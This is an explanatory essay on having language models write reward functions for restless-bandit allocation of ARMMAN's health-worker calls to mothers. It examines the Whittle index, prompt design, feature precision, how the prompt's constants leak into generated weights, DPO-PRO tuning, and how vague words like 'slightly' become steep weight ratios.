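# Turning stated priorities into reward functions with language models, and whether self-reflection makes them more faithful

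## Background: rewards, scarce resources and models that write code

A reward function is computer code that assigns a number to each situation an automated system may meet. An algorithm then searches for the behaviour that gives the highest total over time. For decades people wrote reward functions by hand. Since 2023 researchers have also had large language models write them from instructions in ordinary language, and some let the model revise its code after seeing the results, a step they call self-reflection. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, applied the idea in simulation to a public health problem in India, choosing which mothers should get a phone call from a health worker when the people in charge want to favour, for example, the oldest or the poorest.

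Reinforcement learning is the usual method for turning a reward into behaviour. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes it as the study of how agents learn to make sequential decisions by interacting with an environment. At each step, the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy until the total reward stops rising. Training uses only the reward, not the intention behind it. If the reward is given when people listen to a recorded message, training produces a policy that gets people to listen, whether or not listening leads to what the designer hoped for.

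### Too many mothers, too few callers

ARMMAN is an Indian non-profit that works on maternal and child health in poor communities. Its mMitra service phones pregnant women and new mothers with free recorded advice timed to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. ARMMAN started the service in 2013, according to its *mMitra* page, and an older version of that page gives the number of women reached as 3.6 million. ARMMAN's *Q4 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026) records the service's expansion to five hospitals in Pune.

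Many of the women stop listening. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 22% drop out within three months and that about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) found that about 40% of enrolled women listened for no more than 30 seconds in half of the calls they answered. A live call from a health worker can bring a woman back, because the worker can answer a question or sort out a problem with the phone. But ARMMAN has few health workers. In a trial run with the organisation and described in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), staff had time for about 225 such calls a week in a group of some 7,700 women, or about 3 calls for every 100 women.

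### The calling problem as a restless bandit

Mathematicians call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines and chooses which arm to pull each round. In the classic version, an arm that nobody pulls doesn't change, so a simple ranking of the arms gives the best possible play, as Niño-Mora (2023) recounts in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*. That assumption doesn't hold for mothers, because a woman whom nobody calls this week may start listening again on her own, or stop. Peter Whittle, a mathematician, dropped the assumption in the late 1980s and named the resulting problem the restless bandit.

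In the version that ARMMAN's partners use, each of N mothers is an arm, and time moves in weeks. The model has these parts:

- A state s for each mother, which is 1 ("engaged") if she listened to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds that week, and 0 ("not engaged") if she did not.
- An action for each mother each week: call or no call.
- Four transition probabilities for each mother. They give her chance of being engaged next week if she is engaged now and gets a call, if she is engaged now and gets none, and the same two chances if she is not engaged now.
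- A budget K, the largest number of calls the staff can make in a week.
- A reward R(s) for each mother each week, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t weeks from now worth βᵗ times as much as the same reward today.

The aim is a policy that maximises the expected sum of βᵗ × R(s) over all mothers and all weeks, with at most K calls in any week.

The threshold for "engaged" is a loose convention. Mate and colleagues give the average message length as one minute, while Behari and colleagues give it as 115 seconds, so an engaged week may mean hearing half of a message or only about a quarter of one.

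The transition probabilities have to be estimated from data, and data on how women respond to calls are limited. Behari and colleagues built their simulation on records of 7,668 women over seven weeks. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022) identifies a set of the same size as the part of the trial in which staff called women in fixed rotation. Only 20% of these women received a call. The records contain no direct observations of how the rest respond to one, so any estimate for them must rely on data from similar women. Mate and colleagues did this for their trial by sorting women into 40 clusters and giving everyone in a cluster the same probabilities. Later versions of the system predict the probabilities from each woman's age, income, education and other registration details.

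### What a call is worth: the Whittle index

Even when every probability is known, computing the exact best policy is infeasible. Each week, the planner must account for the combined state of all the mothers, and 7,668 mothers with two possible states each have 2⁷⁶⁶⁸ combinations, a number with more than 2,300 digits. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that restless bandits are in general PSPACE-hard. Computer scientists regard this as stronger evidence of intractability than the better-known NP-hardness.

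Whittle's way round this was to look at one mother at a time. Suppose the planner has only her to think about and receives a small payment λ, in units of reward, for every week without a call. If the payment is tiny, it pays to call her whenever a call does some good. As the payment rises, there comes a point at which calling and not calling are equally attractive. That break-even payment is her Whittle index in her current state:

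W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call)

Here Q is the total discounted reward the planner can expect after taking the given action now and acting as well as possible from then on, with the payment λ included. With only two states the equation rearranges into something easier to read:

W(s) = β × (how much a call raises her chance of being engaged next week) × (how much more it is worth to start a week with her engaged than not engaged)

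So the index measures how much a call would change whether a woman listens, regardless of her need. It is zero both for a woman who will listen anyway and for one who won't listen even after a call.

In an invented example, mothers A and B are both not engaged this week, and β is 0.9. A call would raise A's chance of engaging next week from 10% to 40%, and B's from 50% to 60%. Once engaged, A stays engaged from one week to the next with probability 70% and B with probability 80%, whether or not they are called. Starting a week engaged rather than not engaged is then worth an extra 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 2.17 for A and 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.3) = 1.37 for B. Their indices are 0.9 × 0.3 × 2.17 = 0.59 and 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.37 = 0.12. Each week the planner calculates this index for every mother and calls the K mothers with the highest values.

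The rule is a heuristic and can miss the best policy. It also requires a regularity condition called indexability, which means that as the payment for leaving a mother alone rises, the set of states in which leaving her alone is best never shrinks. Whittle conjectured that the loss per arm would vanish in large populations. In *On an index policy for restless bandits*, Weber and Weiss (1990) showed that as the population and the budget grow in proportion, the best achievable reward per arm approaches that of the easier problem from which Whittle derived his indices, where the budget has to hold only on average.

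Mate and colleagues tested the rule on 23,003 women, divided into three groups, for seven weeks. Compared with a group that got no extra calls, index-based calling cut the cumulative fall in engagement by 32% (p = 0.044). The same number of calls in fixed rotation cut it by 5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.74). Index-based calling cut the fall by 28% relative to fixed rotation, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.098). The pattern suggests that choosing whom to call mattered more than calling itself. ARMMAN deployed the system in April 2022, and Verma and colleagues count more than 350,000 mothers who benefited before the project ended in the summer of 2025.

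A learned alternative to Whittle's method does not need known transition probabilities. Where Whittle's method adds a subsidy to the reward for leaving a mother alone, this one subtracts a penalty λ for every call. A policy network learns which mothers are worth calling at a given penalty. A second network learns the penalty itself, which rises when the calls would exceed the budget and falls when some of the budget is left over. Killian, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced this second network in *Restless and Uncertain*. Zhao, Behari and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Pretrained Model for Restless Bandits via Multi-arm Generalization*, then trained a single policy network for all arms. It takes each person's features as input, so experience with one mother improves decisions about others, and the network does not need retraining when new mothers join. Behari and colleagues build on this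 learned version, which suits their work because trying out many different rewards requires a solver that accepts any reward.

### Where a priority enters

The transition probabilities describe how people behave, and the budget describes how many staff there are. The reward is the only part of the model where someone states what matters. ARMMAN's deployed system used the simplest reward, R(s) = s, which gives one point for each engaged mother and none for the others.

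That reward treats everyone alike in a narrow sense. A week of listening counts the same whoever does the listening, but the calls themselves go where they change most, so a group that responds weakly to calls will get few of them. Suppose ARMMAN wants to give older mothers more weight. The reward can then depend on a mother's features as well as her state, for example

R(s, z) = s + s × (1 if the mother is in the oldest age group, 0 if not)

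where z stands for her registration details. An engaged week now earns two points for the oldest mothers and one point for everyone else. Multiplying all of a mother's rewards by some number multiplies her Whittle index by the same number, which is why a term in the reward can move her up the list. How far it moves her depends on who else is on it. If B in the example above belongs to the oldest group and A does not, the new reward lifts B's index from 0.12 to 0.25, and A at 0.59 still gets the call. B would need a weight of nearly five to overtake her. Among mothers with similar indices, a weight of 1.1 might be enough to reorder the whole list.

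The available data also limit which groups a reward can favour. The ARMMAN data hold 43 features for each woman, including age, income, education, language, phone ownership and preferred time for calls. Wang and colleagues note that ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, and used income and education as markers of disadvantage. There are sound reasons for leaving such categories out, but a planner who asked for priority to a disadvantaged caste would get, at best, a reward based on proxies for caste.

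Listening time is also a proxy, since the reward counts seconds on the phone while ARMMAN's goal is healthier mothers and babies. Verma and colleagues report a later study in which interviewers, who did not know which women had received calls, asked them about their health after the birth. Women whom the system had selected and staff had called scored higher on still taking calcium pills than comparable women without calls (0.306 against 0.244, p = 0.041). They also scored higher on still taking iron pills (0.283 against 0.234, p = 0.098). Verma and colleagues count the iron result as significant, although it misses the usual threshold. The study suggests that engagement is a tolerable proxy for health behaviour.

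Instead of putting a priority into the reward, a planner could reserve a share of the calls for some group. There is a literature on restless bandits with fairness constraints of this sort, which Behari and colleagues mention as a possible extension of their work. A reserved share controls who gets the calls, while a weight in the reward controls how much the planner values the results. The weight is more flexible, but its consequences are harder to foresee.

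ARMMAN's priorities shift when it enters a new region or its population changes. Until recently, changing the reward to match took a specialist, because the health experts who know which women need more help do not usually write code for bandit solvers. A language model might be able to turn their priorities into that code.

### From judging behaviour to writing rewards: a short history

Specialists also found reward design difficult. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% said they designed rewards by trial and error and 89% said the results were sub-optimal.

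At first, researchers used the language model as a judge. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) had users describe the behaviour they wanted, such as a versatile style of negotiation, in a few words or examples. During training, GPT-3 judged from a transcript whether the agent's behaviour fitted the description, and a small program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. The resulting agents matched the users' objectives better than agents whose reward came from a conventional model trained on the same examples. But training requires a great many answers from the language model, and the reward exists only as a series of verdicts, with no formula that people can read.

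Writing the reward as code removes both difficulties, since the model does its work once and the result is readable text. In June 2023, *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues) gave GPT-4 ready-made reward terms for simulated robots, such as the distance between the robot's body height and a target height, and had it choose the targets and weights. This method handled 90% of 17 tasks, against 50% for a system in which the model sequenced predefined movements. In September, *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) dropped these terms and let the model write any code, given a short Python description of the environment. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as those trained on rewards written by experts, or better. In October, Eureka (Ma and colleagues) generated rewards from the environment's own source code and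 refined them over several rounds using training statistics. It beat the experts' rewards on 83% of 29 tasks.

In Text2Reward, a language model was asked to write a reward that would make a simulated four-legged robot lie down. Training succeeded, but the robot lay down the wrong way up. The instruction had not said which side should face the ground, and the model's technically sound reward reflected the wrong reading. A user had to look at the result and correct it.

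In robotics such cases are a minor problem, because there is usually an independent test of success. Ma and colleagues include the test in their definition of the problem. They start with a world, a learning algorithm and a fitness function F that scores any policy, and look for the reward whose trained policy scores highest on F. F might record whether one robot hand has passed an object to the other. The generated reward is then a means to an agreed end. Much of what it adds is reward shaping, meaning bonus terms that steer or speed up learning, and badly chosen bonuses will show up in the F score.

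When Behari and colleagues applied the approach to resource allocation in 2024, using Google's Gemini Pro, they no longer had that test, because no instrument measures whether a policy has favoured older mothers by the right amount. They wrote a reference reward for each instruction but used it only to score the finished policies. This was reasonable, since a health planner who already had such a formula would not need a language model. The models in all these studies are several generations behind those of 2026. Today's models would no doubt write cleaner code, but they would still lack F. In allocation, the reward function is itself the statement of the goal, so when it is wrong, the system still counts a high-scoring policy as a success.

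Any system of this kind therefore raises the questions of whether the reward function the model writes matches what the person asked for, and whether the match improves if the model then judges and rewrites its own reward functions.

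## From a sentence to reward code

A health planner using Behari and colleagues' Decision-Language Model supplies only a sentence, such as "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." The researchers put this sentence into a longer prompt that describes the data and sets rules for the code. Gemini Pro returns a reward function as one line of Python, which goes straight into the simulator.

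### The prompt and the reply

The prompt begins with the setting (phone calls to mothers in India), the planner's sentence and the two inputs the function may use: the mother's state and the array of her 43 features, numbered from 0. The first seven features are sensitive, and the researchers do not use them. The other 36 are all yes-or-no facts:

| Feature numbers | What they record |
|---|---|
| 7–11 | Five age brackets, from 10–20 to 51–60 |
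| 12–15 | Language: Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati, Kannada |
| 16–22 | Seven levels of education, from illiterate to postgraduate |
| 23–25 | Owner of the phone: the woman, her husband, the family |
| 26–31 | Six preferred times for calls, from 8:30am to 9:30pm |
| 32–34 | Registration with an NGO, with ARMMAN or with a PHC (primary health centre) |
| 35–42 | Eight income brackets, from no income to above 30,000 |

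A planner who cares about mothers over 35 is out of luck, because 35 falls in the middle of a bracket.

The function must fit on a single line, use only standard Python and combine features with "and" and "or". The reward must be positive. It must also rise with the state, because if a function rewarded age alone, an older mother would earn the same reward whether she listened or not, and calling her would gain the planner nothing.

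The prompt also contains a worked example, in which the goal is to favour mothers who are both older and rich. The reasoning matches "older" to feature 11 and "rich" to feature 42, and arrives at `state * (agent_feats[11] and agent_feats[42])`. The sample answer that follows has something extra:

```
state * 0.1 + 2 * state * (agent_feats[11] and agent_feats[42])
```

The small first term makes sense because the goal was to prioritise everyone to some extent, and without that term mothers outside the group would earn nothing for listening. But the reasoning includes no justification for the values 0.1 and 2.

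Finally, the researchers ask for a "unique new reward" for the planner's own sentence and attach the best earlier attempts, if there are any. For the "oldest" task, Behari and colleagues print two of the functions that came back (tidied here):

```
3 * state + 4 * state * (agent_feats[9] or agent_feats[10] or agent_feats[11])
state * 0.1 + 2 * state * (agent_feats[10] or agent_feats[11])
```

Features 9, 10 and 11 stand for ages 31–40, 41–50 and 51–60. An engaged mother of 45 earns 7 points a week under the first function and 2.1 under the second, while an engaged mother of 25 earns 3 and 0.1. The reference reward is `state * 0.1 + 2 * state * agent_feats[11]`. Only the top bracket counts as "the oldest" in this formula, so the mother of 45 earns just 0.1.

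### Three decisions in one line

Writing any of these lines requires deciding which features identify the named group, how to combine them, and how large the weights should be. The planner's sentence rarely specifies all three. In the two functions above, the model extended "oldest" to cover two or three brackets, joined them with "or", and chose two quite different pairs of weights. A wrong choice produces no error message because the code still runs.

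This can easily happen with another of the sixteen test instructions, which favours "both the youngest and oldest by age". No mother is both under 21 and over 50, so the code needs "or" where the English has "and". With "and", the condition would be false for everyone and the reward would reduce to `state * 0.1`. No group would then have priority, because multiplying every mother's reward by the same number leaves their ranking unchanged. But "and" is correct when the priority is mothers who want calls before 10:30am and are registered with an NGO, because "or" would prioritise every NGO-registered mother whatever her preferred time.

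The model sometimes gave each feature its own bonus, which made the choice unnecessary. One function for a different task added 5 points for the youngest bracket, 4 for ages 21–30, 3 for speaking Gujarati and 2 for using a family phone. A mother gets every bonus that applies to her, so the function favours mothers to different degrees instead of singling out one named group.

### Finding the right features

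Behari and colleagues use precision and recall to compare the features in the generated reward function with those in the reference reward. Precision is the share of the generated function's features that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's features that the generated function includes. If the reference uses feature 11 and the generated function uses features 10 and 11, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1.

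The table below covers ten of the sixteen tasks. Its precision figures are for one-shot generation, which uses the first function the model writes, with no feedback. Logical recall measures how often the model combined features correctly. It applies only to tasks where the reference uses several features, and counts only functions that contained all of them.

| Group the instruction favours | Condition in the reference reward | Precision | Logical recall |
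|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer calls 12:30–3:30pm and registered with an NGO | That time slot and NGO | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Hindi speakers | Hindi | 0.93 | – |
| Lowest income groups | No income, or up to 5,000, or 5,001–10,000 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Youngest and oldest | Ages 10–20 or 51–60 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Oldest | Ages 51–60 | 0.49 | – |
| Middle 40% by income | Any of three brackets from 10,001 to 25,000 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
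| Likely to work early in the morning and late at night | Calls 8:30–10:30am or 12:30–3:30pm | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Bottom 12.5% by income | Up to 5,000 | 0.27 | – |
| Women who do not own their own phone | Husband's or family's phone | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Technical challenges in reaching the phone | Husband's or family's phone | 0.04 | 0.62 |

One-shot precision fell below 0.5 on half of the sixteen tasks, so Behari and colleagues are too generous when they describe precision and recall as consistently high. Recall was perfect for Hindi speakers and averaged about 0.7 over the first eight tasks.

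The tasks at the top of the table require little more than looking up a feature, because "Hindi" and "NGO" appear in the feature list in the planner's own words. "Oldest" and "bottom 12.5%" are harder because they refer to a scale without giving a usable cut-off. The prompt lists the income brackets but not how many women fall into each, so the model cannot work out which bracket holds the poorest eighth.

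*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports a sample outcome from the same programme, using a simulation of 2,100 mothers. Women aged 51–60 account for about 1% of the engagement, and women aged 41–50 for about 7%. A planner who wanted to help older mothers might well mean both age groups, yet a function that includes both loses half its precision.

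The same figures cast doubt on the reference reward for "middle income". Mothers with incomes of 10,000 or less account for about 58% of the engagement. If engagement is similar across incomes, the middle 40% of the population lies mostly in the 5,001–10,000 bracket, which the reference leaves out. The reference for early and late workers is also hard to defend, since it matches late-night work to calls in the early afternoon. Part of the model's poor precision on these tasks may therefore be due to flaws in the reference rewards.

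The priority "Technical challenges in reaching the phone" is harder still. No feature has that name, so the model must infer what the difficulty is and then find a feature that represents it. A woman may have trouble because she shares a phone, cannot read the screen, or is at work when the call comes. The researchers chose the first of these for their reference function. One of the model's functions favoured mothers who were illiterate, whose husband owned the phone, or who wanted evening calls. That reading is sensible, and some planners might prefer it to the reference, but its precision is only one third.

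The function with bonuses for young women and Gujarati speakers also came from this instruction, and it looks like a plain mistake. Low precision on vague instructions therefore reflects both mistakes like this one and defensible readings. A stronger model would presumably make fewer mistakes, but only the planner can decide which defensible reading is right.

Recall was only 0.11 for the task about women who do not own their own phone, which is puzzling because the instruction is direct and the feature list covers phone ownership. A likely explanation is that the model often wrote the condition as "not feature 23", where feature 23 means that the phone belongs to the woman. This picks out the same women as the reference, but it shares no feature with the reference and so scores zero on both measures. The policies for this task did score well under the reference reward, which is one reason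 not to treat feature recall as a measure of faithfulness.

All of these instructions were in English, although the planners work in India. CeRAI's *LLM-based Fine Tuning of Restless Multi-armed Bandits for Public Health* describes a project at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras to find out what biases appear when the instructions are in several languages, including ones with little training data.

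### Combining them

Logical recall ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across the twelve tasks where it applies. These figures overstate how often the functions captured the whole condition, because they exclude any function that missed a feature. For women without their own phone, average recall was 0.17 even after reflection, so at most 17% of the functions can have contained both reference features. Logical recall for this task was 0.69, so at most about 12% had the whole condition as the researchers wrote it. For the youngest and oldest, where recall was 0.89 in one-shot generation, the same calculation gives at most about 76%.

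The lowest figure, 0.62 for technical challenges, also has by far the widest error margin (±0.10), presumably because so few functions qualified. One function that did contain both phone features still combined them with age incorrectly. It required a mother to be aged 31–50 and also to meet at least one of three conditions: being 51–60, using her husband's phone or using a family phone. Nobody aged 31–50 is also 51–60, so the 51–60 condition has no effect, and the 31–50 requirement excludes most of the women whom the reference favours.

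### Where the weights came from

All sixteen reference rewards have the form `state * 0.1 + 2 * state * (condition)`, and so does the sample answer in the prompt, including the two constants. The model therefore sees the template for every reference reward. Behari and colleagues write that the reference reward is unknown to the model, which is true only of the reward for each particular task. The sample answer also uses feature 11, so deleting `and agent_feats[42]` from it leaves exactly the reference reward for the "oldest" task.

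The model did not simply copy. The reference has only one feature, so a recall of 0.72 means that 28% of the one-shot functions for this task did not use feature 11. The request for a "unique new reward" may have discouraged copying. But the constants do appear in the output. Of the twelve generated functions that Behari and colleagues print across four tasks, six have 0.1 as the base weight, and three have both 0.1 and 2. Twelve hand-picked functions are a small sample, and a programmer might choose a round number like 2 unprompted, but a base weight of 0.1 in half of them is harder to attribute to chance.

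This weakens the evidence that the model can find suitable weights by itself. For example, when the instruction favoured middle-aged Marathi speakers, the model chose a function with weights of 0.1 and 3.5 over one with weights of 2 and 2. Behari and colleagues point out that the chosen weights are closer to the reference and present the choice as a case of reflection helping to tune them. But the prompt already contained the 0.1, and the model only had to choose between two candidates, one of which resembled the sample answer.

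They also offer a theoretical argument. They assume the right reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w*. The model tries weights from a grid of powers of some number α (often 10 in practice, they report), and a judge V rates the outcome of each trial. They prove that if V's rating never falls when every weight moves closer to w*, some transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can find the best weights on the grid. The number of trials it needs is proportional to the number of features times the size of the grid.

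The proof shows that some transformer could carry out this search, but not that Gemini Pro does, and it assumes the right features and a reliable judge. Even under those assumptions, searching for two weights on a grid of five values could take up to ten trials, while the experiments allowed four candidate functions per run. A grid of powers of ten also doesn't contain 2, so a generated function with a 2 in it did not come from this kind of search.

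The shared constants matter mainly for the claim that the system comes close to human reward design, because the prompt included the humans' weights. They matter less for comparing one-shot generation with reflection, since both start from the same prompt. An easy way to test how much the constants helped would be to change them in the example to, say, 1 and 0.3 and see whether the generated weights change to match. A separate question is how weights of 2 and 0.1 relate to the word "slightly".

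### Rewards from a description of the world

Xie and colleagues also show the model worked examples in Text2Reward, their system for robots, but they take more care to keep the answer out of the prompt. Their library pairs instructions with tested reward code. For each new instruction, they remove the expert code for that task from the library, then add the most similar remaining example to the prompt. They also run most tasks with no example.

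Their prompt has Python classes instead of the health prompt's numbered list of features. The robot's class gives the positions of its gripper fingers, and a chair's class gives its pose and the points on its surface. The model writes a dense reward, which gives feedback at every step instead of only on success. To get a robot to push a chair to a mark, the reward might subtract the distance between the gripper and the chair, add a bonus for coming close, and penalize tipping the chair over.

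Comparing reward functions written with and without an example shows how much a model takes from it. Given an example that divides a task into stages, GPT-4 divided the new task into approaching, grasping and lifting. Without one, it added all the terms together, and training usually went worse. But for opening a door, the function written with an example left out a reward for the movement of the door itself, and training lagged. GPT-4 was stronger than many models of its time and still took its structure from whatever example it had, so Gemini Pro probably didn't ignore the constants.

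Text2Reward also gives better evidence that a model can choose weights. For the task of picking up a cube, the generated code had much the same structure as the expert's but different weights, and the resulting policy succeeded more often. This result cannot come from matching a reference answer, because robotics has an independent test of success.

Xie and colleagues run the generated code before training and return any error messages to the model, which cut the error rate from 10% to near zero. This catches mistakes that stop the code from running, such as a misspelt variable or mismatched array sizes, but would not catch a logical mistake such as an "and" that should have been an "or".

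### Training a model to write rewards

Both systems use a general-purpose model without further training and put all the guidance into the prompt. Kim and colleagues instead train a smaller model for ARMMAN's problem, using pairs of better and worse reward functions. They begin with 190 instructions similar to those of Behari and colleagues. For each instruction, a language model writes 20 candidate functions, and the researchers calculate and simulate the Whittle index policy for each candidate. They draw 50 pairs of candidates per instruction, 9,500 in all. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the simulated outcomes and picks the better function in each pair. It judges each pair ten times to show how certain the choice is.

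The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair, it minimises

loss = −log σ( b × [ log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse)) ] )

where P is the probability that the model in training writes a given function in reply to the instruction, P₀ is the same probability before this training began, b sets how strongly the model may depart from its starting point, and σ is a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better function more than it did at the start.

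The difficulty is that the judge may be wrong. Kim and colleagues' version, DPO-PRO, therefore treats close votes with suspicion. Let q be the share of the ten votes that went to the first function. The method replaces q with the least convenient value nearby:

p = q ± √(ρ × q × (1 − q))

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The sign is whichever goes against the model's current leaning, and ρ sets the degree of caution. If seven of ten votes favour the first function and the model already leans that way, then with ρ = 0.1 the method uses 0.7 − 0.145, or about 0.56, which is barely a preference. If all ten votes agree, the formula changes nothing.

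In one published pair, the instruction was to focus on mothers with high education. The first function subtracted seven features, apparently the seven levels of education. Since every mother has exactly one level, each gets −1 whatever she does, and a call cannot change the reward. The second function rewarded only engaged mothers with one feature, apparently graduates, and left out postgraduates. GPT-4o mini correctly chose the second. But a model trained on this pair learns mainly that a reward should depend on listening, and little about what "high education" means.

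Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and had GPT-4o mini compare the resulting policies with policies from reward functions in the training data. They also simulated noisy labels by flipping preferences with a probability of 30% and repeated the training. The table shows how often the new policy won. DrDPO is an earlier method that guards against errors in the whole dataset.

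| Labels | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the judge gave them | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| With 30% noise | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

They take this as evidence that DPO-PRO copes better with noise. This is strange evidence, because a robust method's performance should fall less than that of other methods when the labels get worse, but DPO-PRO's win rate nearly doubled.

The pattern did not hold up in a fuller study. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used the same task with Phi-3 Mini, a smaller open model from Microsoft. With ρ again at 0.1, DPO-PRO won 17.7% of comparisons without added noise and 14.4% with it. But average reward under Behari and colleagues' reference functions rose with noise for every method. Kim and colleagues suggest the labels were already unreliable and the extra noise kept the models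 from learning accidental patterns in them. If so, GPT-4o mini's verdicts contained rather little information about what the researchers would have wanted.

This study also tested the Decision-Language Model, running on Gemini 2.0 with reflection. It had an average reward of 6,073, against 5,905 for the best tuned model, and a win rate of 24.8%, against 17.8%. Kim and colleagues call the performance comparable, which is fair for the reward but understates the gap in win rate. The comparison can't show how much of the lead is due to reflection, because Gemini 2.0 is also a far more capable model than Phi-3 Mini.

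The tuned model takes less computation to use. The Decision-Language Model simulates every candidate before judging it, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of mothers. The tuned model writes its function in the same time for any population, and an organisation with sensitive data can run it on its own machines. Tuning it first requires solving and simulating 3,800 reward functions and collecting 95,000 verdicts.

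Two examples show that training does not remove the three decisions. Asked to "prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries", the model trained with ordinary DPO gave bonuses for age, low education and low income. The model trained with DPO-PRO left out the income bonus but kept the one for education, which the request had not mentioned either. Kim and colleagues present leaving out the income bonus as the more cautious reading. For "prioritize midday calls and NGO-registered users", both models joined the two conditions with "and". An NGO-registered mother who prefers morning calls may therefore get no bonus from either function, although the planner could easily have meant to include her.

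## How much is "slightly"?

All sixteen of Behari and colleagues' test instructions contain the word "slightly" or "slight". Under the reference rewards, a week of engagement earns 2.1 points for a mother in the named group and 0.1 for any other mother, a weight ratio of 21 to 1. Under the instruction to "slightly focus on the oldest", one week of listening by a mother of 55 counts as much as 21 weeks by a mother of 30.

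Few planners would call that slight. But a priority can be small in its wording, in the reward weights, or in its effect on who gets help, and being small in one doesn't make it small in the others. Here, a mild word became a steep ratio in the reward weights. Even a modest ratio can redirect every call or none, depending on who is enrolled.

### One word, many ratios

Most of the functions that Behari and colleagues print have the form `a * state + b * state * (condition)`. An engaged mother earns a + b if she meets the condition and a if she doesn't. Only the ratio of these two rewards, (a + b) / a, affects the ranking.

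| Group the instruction favours | Function | Others earn | Named group earns | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | Reference | 0.1 | 2.1 | 21 |
| Oldest | One-shot | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.67 |
| Oldest | After reflection | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Youngest and oldest | One-shot | 4 | 14 (oldest), 21 (youngest) | 3.5 and 5.25 |
| Youngest and oldest | After reflection | 0.1 | 10.1 (oldest), 14.1 (youngest) | 101 and 141 |
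| Middle-aged Marathi speakers | Candidate the model chose | 0.1 | 3.6 | 36 |
| Middle-aged Marathi speakers | Candidate the model rejected | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The same word, "slightly", produced ratios from 1.2 to 141. For the oldest, Behari and colleagues present a case of reflection refining the weights, but it lowered the ratio from 1.67 to 1.2. The resulting function is the closest to the ordinary sense of "slightly" and the furthest from the reference, which has a ratio of 21. For the youngest and oldest, the ratio rose from single figures to more than 100.

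Behari and colleagues may have found a steep ratio convenient because a strong priority is easier to see in a simulation than a weak one. But the ratio doesn't change with the wording. The sample answer in the prompt uses the same ratio, although its instruction is to "emphasize" a group, without "slightly".

A ratio can be read as an exchange rate. At 1.2, the planner will give up as many as 1.2 weeks of listening by other mothers to gain one week in the named group, and at 21 it will give up as many as 21 weeks. All sixteen instructions also begin with "while still prioritizing all", followed in one case by a request to infer who is at risk. That phrase is hard to reconcile with an exchange rate of 21.

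### What a ratio does to the call list

A weight on a mother's reward multiplies her Whittle index, or break-even payment, by the same number. The reason lies in the equation that Behari and colleagues use for each mother, in which the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = R(s) − λ × cost(a) + β × (expected Q next week)

where λ is the charge for a call. Multiply both the reward R and the charge λ by some number w, and every Q in the equation grows by the factor w. The comparison between calling and not calling comes out as before. So if calling and not calling were equally attractive at a charge of 0.26, they are now equally attractive at 0.26 × w, and that is the mother's new index.

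Suppose that every mother outside the named group has an index of 0.30, and that there are more mothers than calls both inside and outside the group. The table shows the effect of each of the three ratios for "the oldest" if the mothers in the group all start at 0.26, and if they all start at 0.10.

| Index of the named group | With ratio 1.2 | With ratio 1.67 | With ratio 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.312: gets every contested call | 0.433: every call | 5.46: every call |
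| 0.10 | 0.12: gets none | 0.167: none | 2.1: every call |

In the top row, the group goes from no calls to all of them once the ratio passes 0.30 / 0.26, or about 1.15, so the smallest ratio in the row has the same effect as the largest. In the bottom row, the switch comes at a ratio of 3. A small weight can therefore produce a large shift in outcomes, and a planner who saw only the weight of 1.2 could not tell whether it would.

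Real indices are spread out, so the jump is less abrupt. If the last mother to get a call has an index of 0.30, a ratio of w brings in members of the named group whose index is between 0.30 / w and 0.30. The lower limit is 0.25 at a ratio of 1.2, 0.18 at 1.67, and 0.014 at 21. The cut-off itself rises as they come in, so these figures overstate the effect for a large group. How far the calls move depends on how many mothers are in that range. A ratio of 21 comes close to absolute priority because it brings in almost everyone in the group who would benefit from a call, though it has no effect on a mother whose index is zero.

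The size of the group matters as well. At the ARMMAN trial's rate of calling, a population of 2,100 would get roughly 60 calls a week. If women over 50 make up 1% of that population, there are 21 of them, and even absolute priority could give them at most about a third of the calls. Hindi speakers accounted for 35% of the engaged weeks in one of the simulated samples that Behari and colleagues print. If they made up a similar share of the 2,100, there would be over 700 of them, and a ratio of 21 could give them all the calls every week. Both groups' instructions use the words "slightly focus on", and both reference rewards use the same ratio.

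### Steep ratios, small differences

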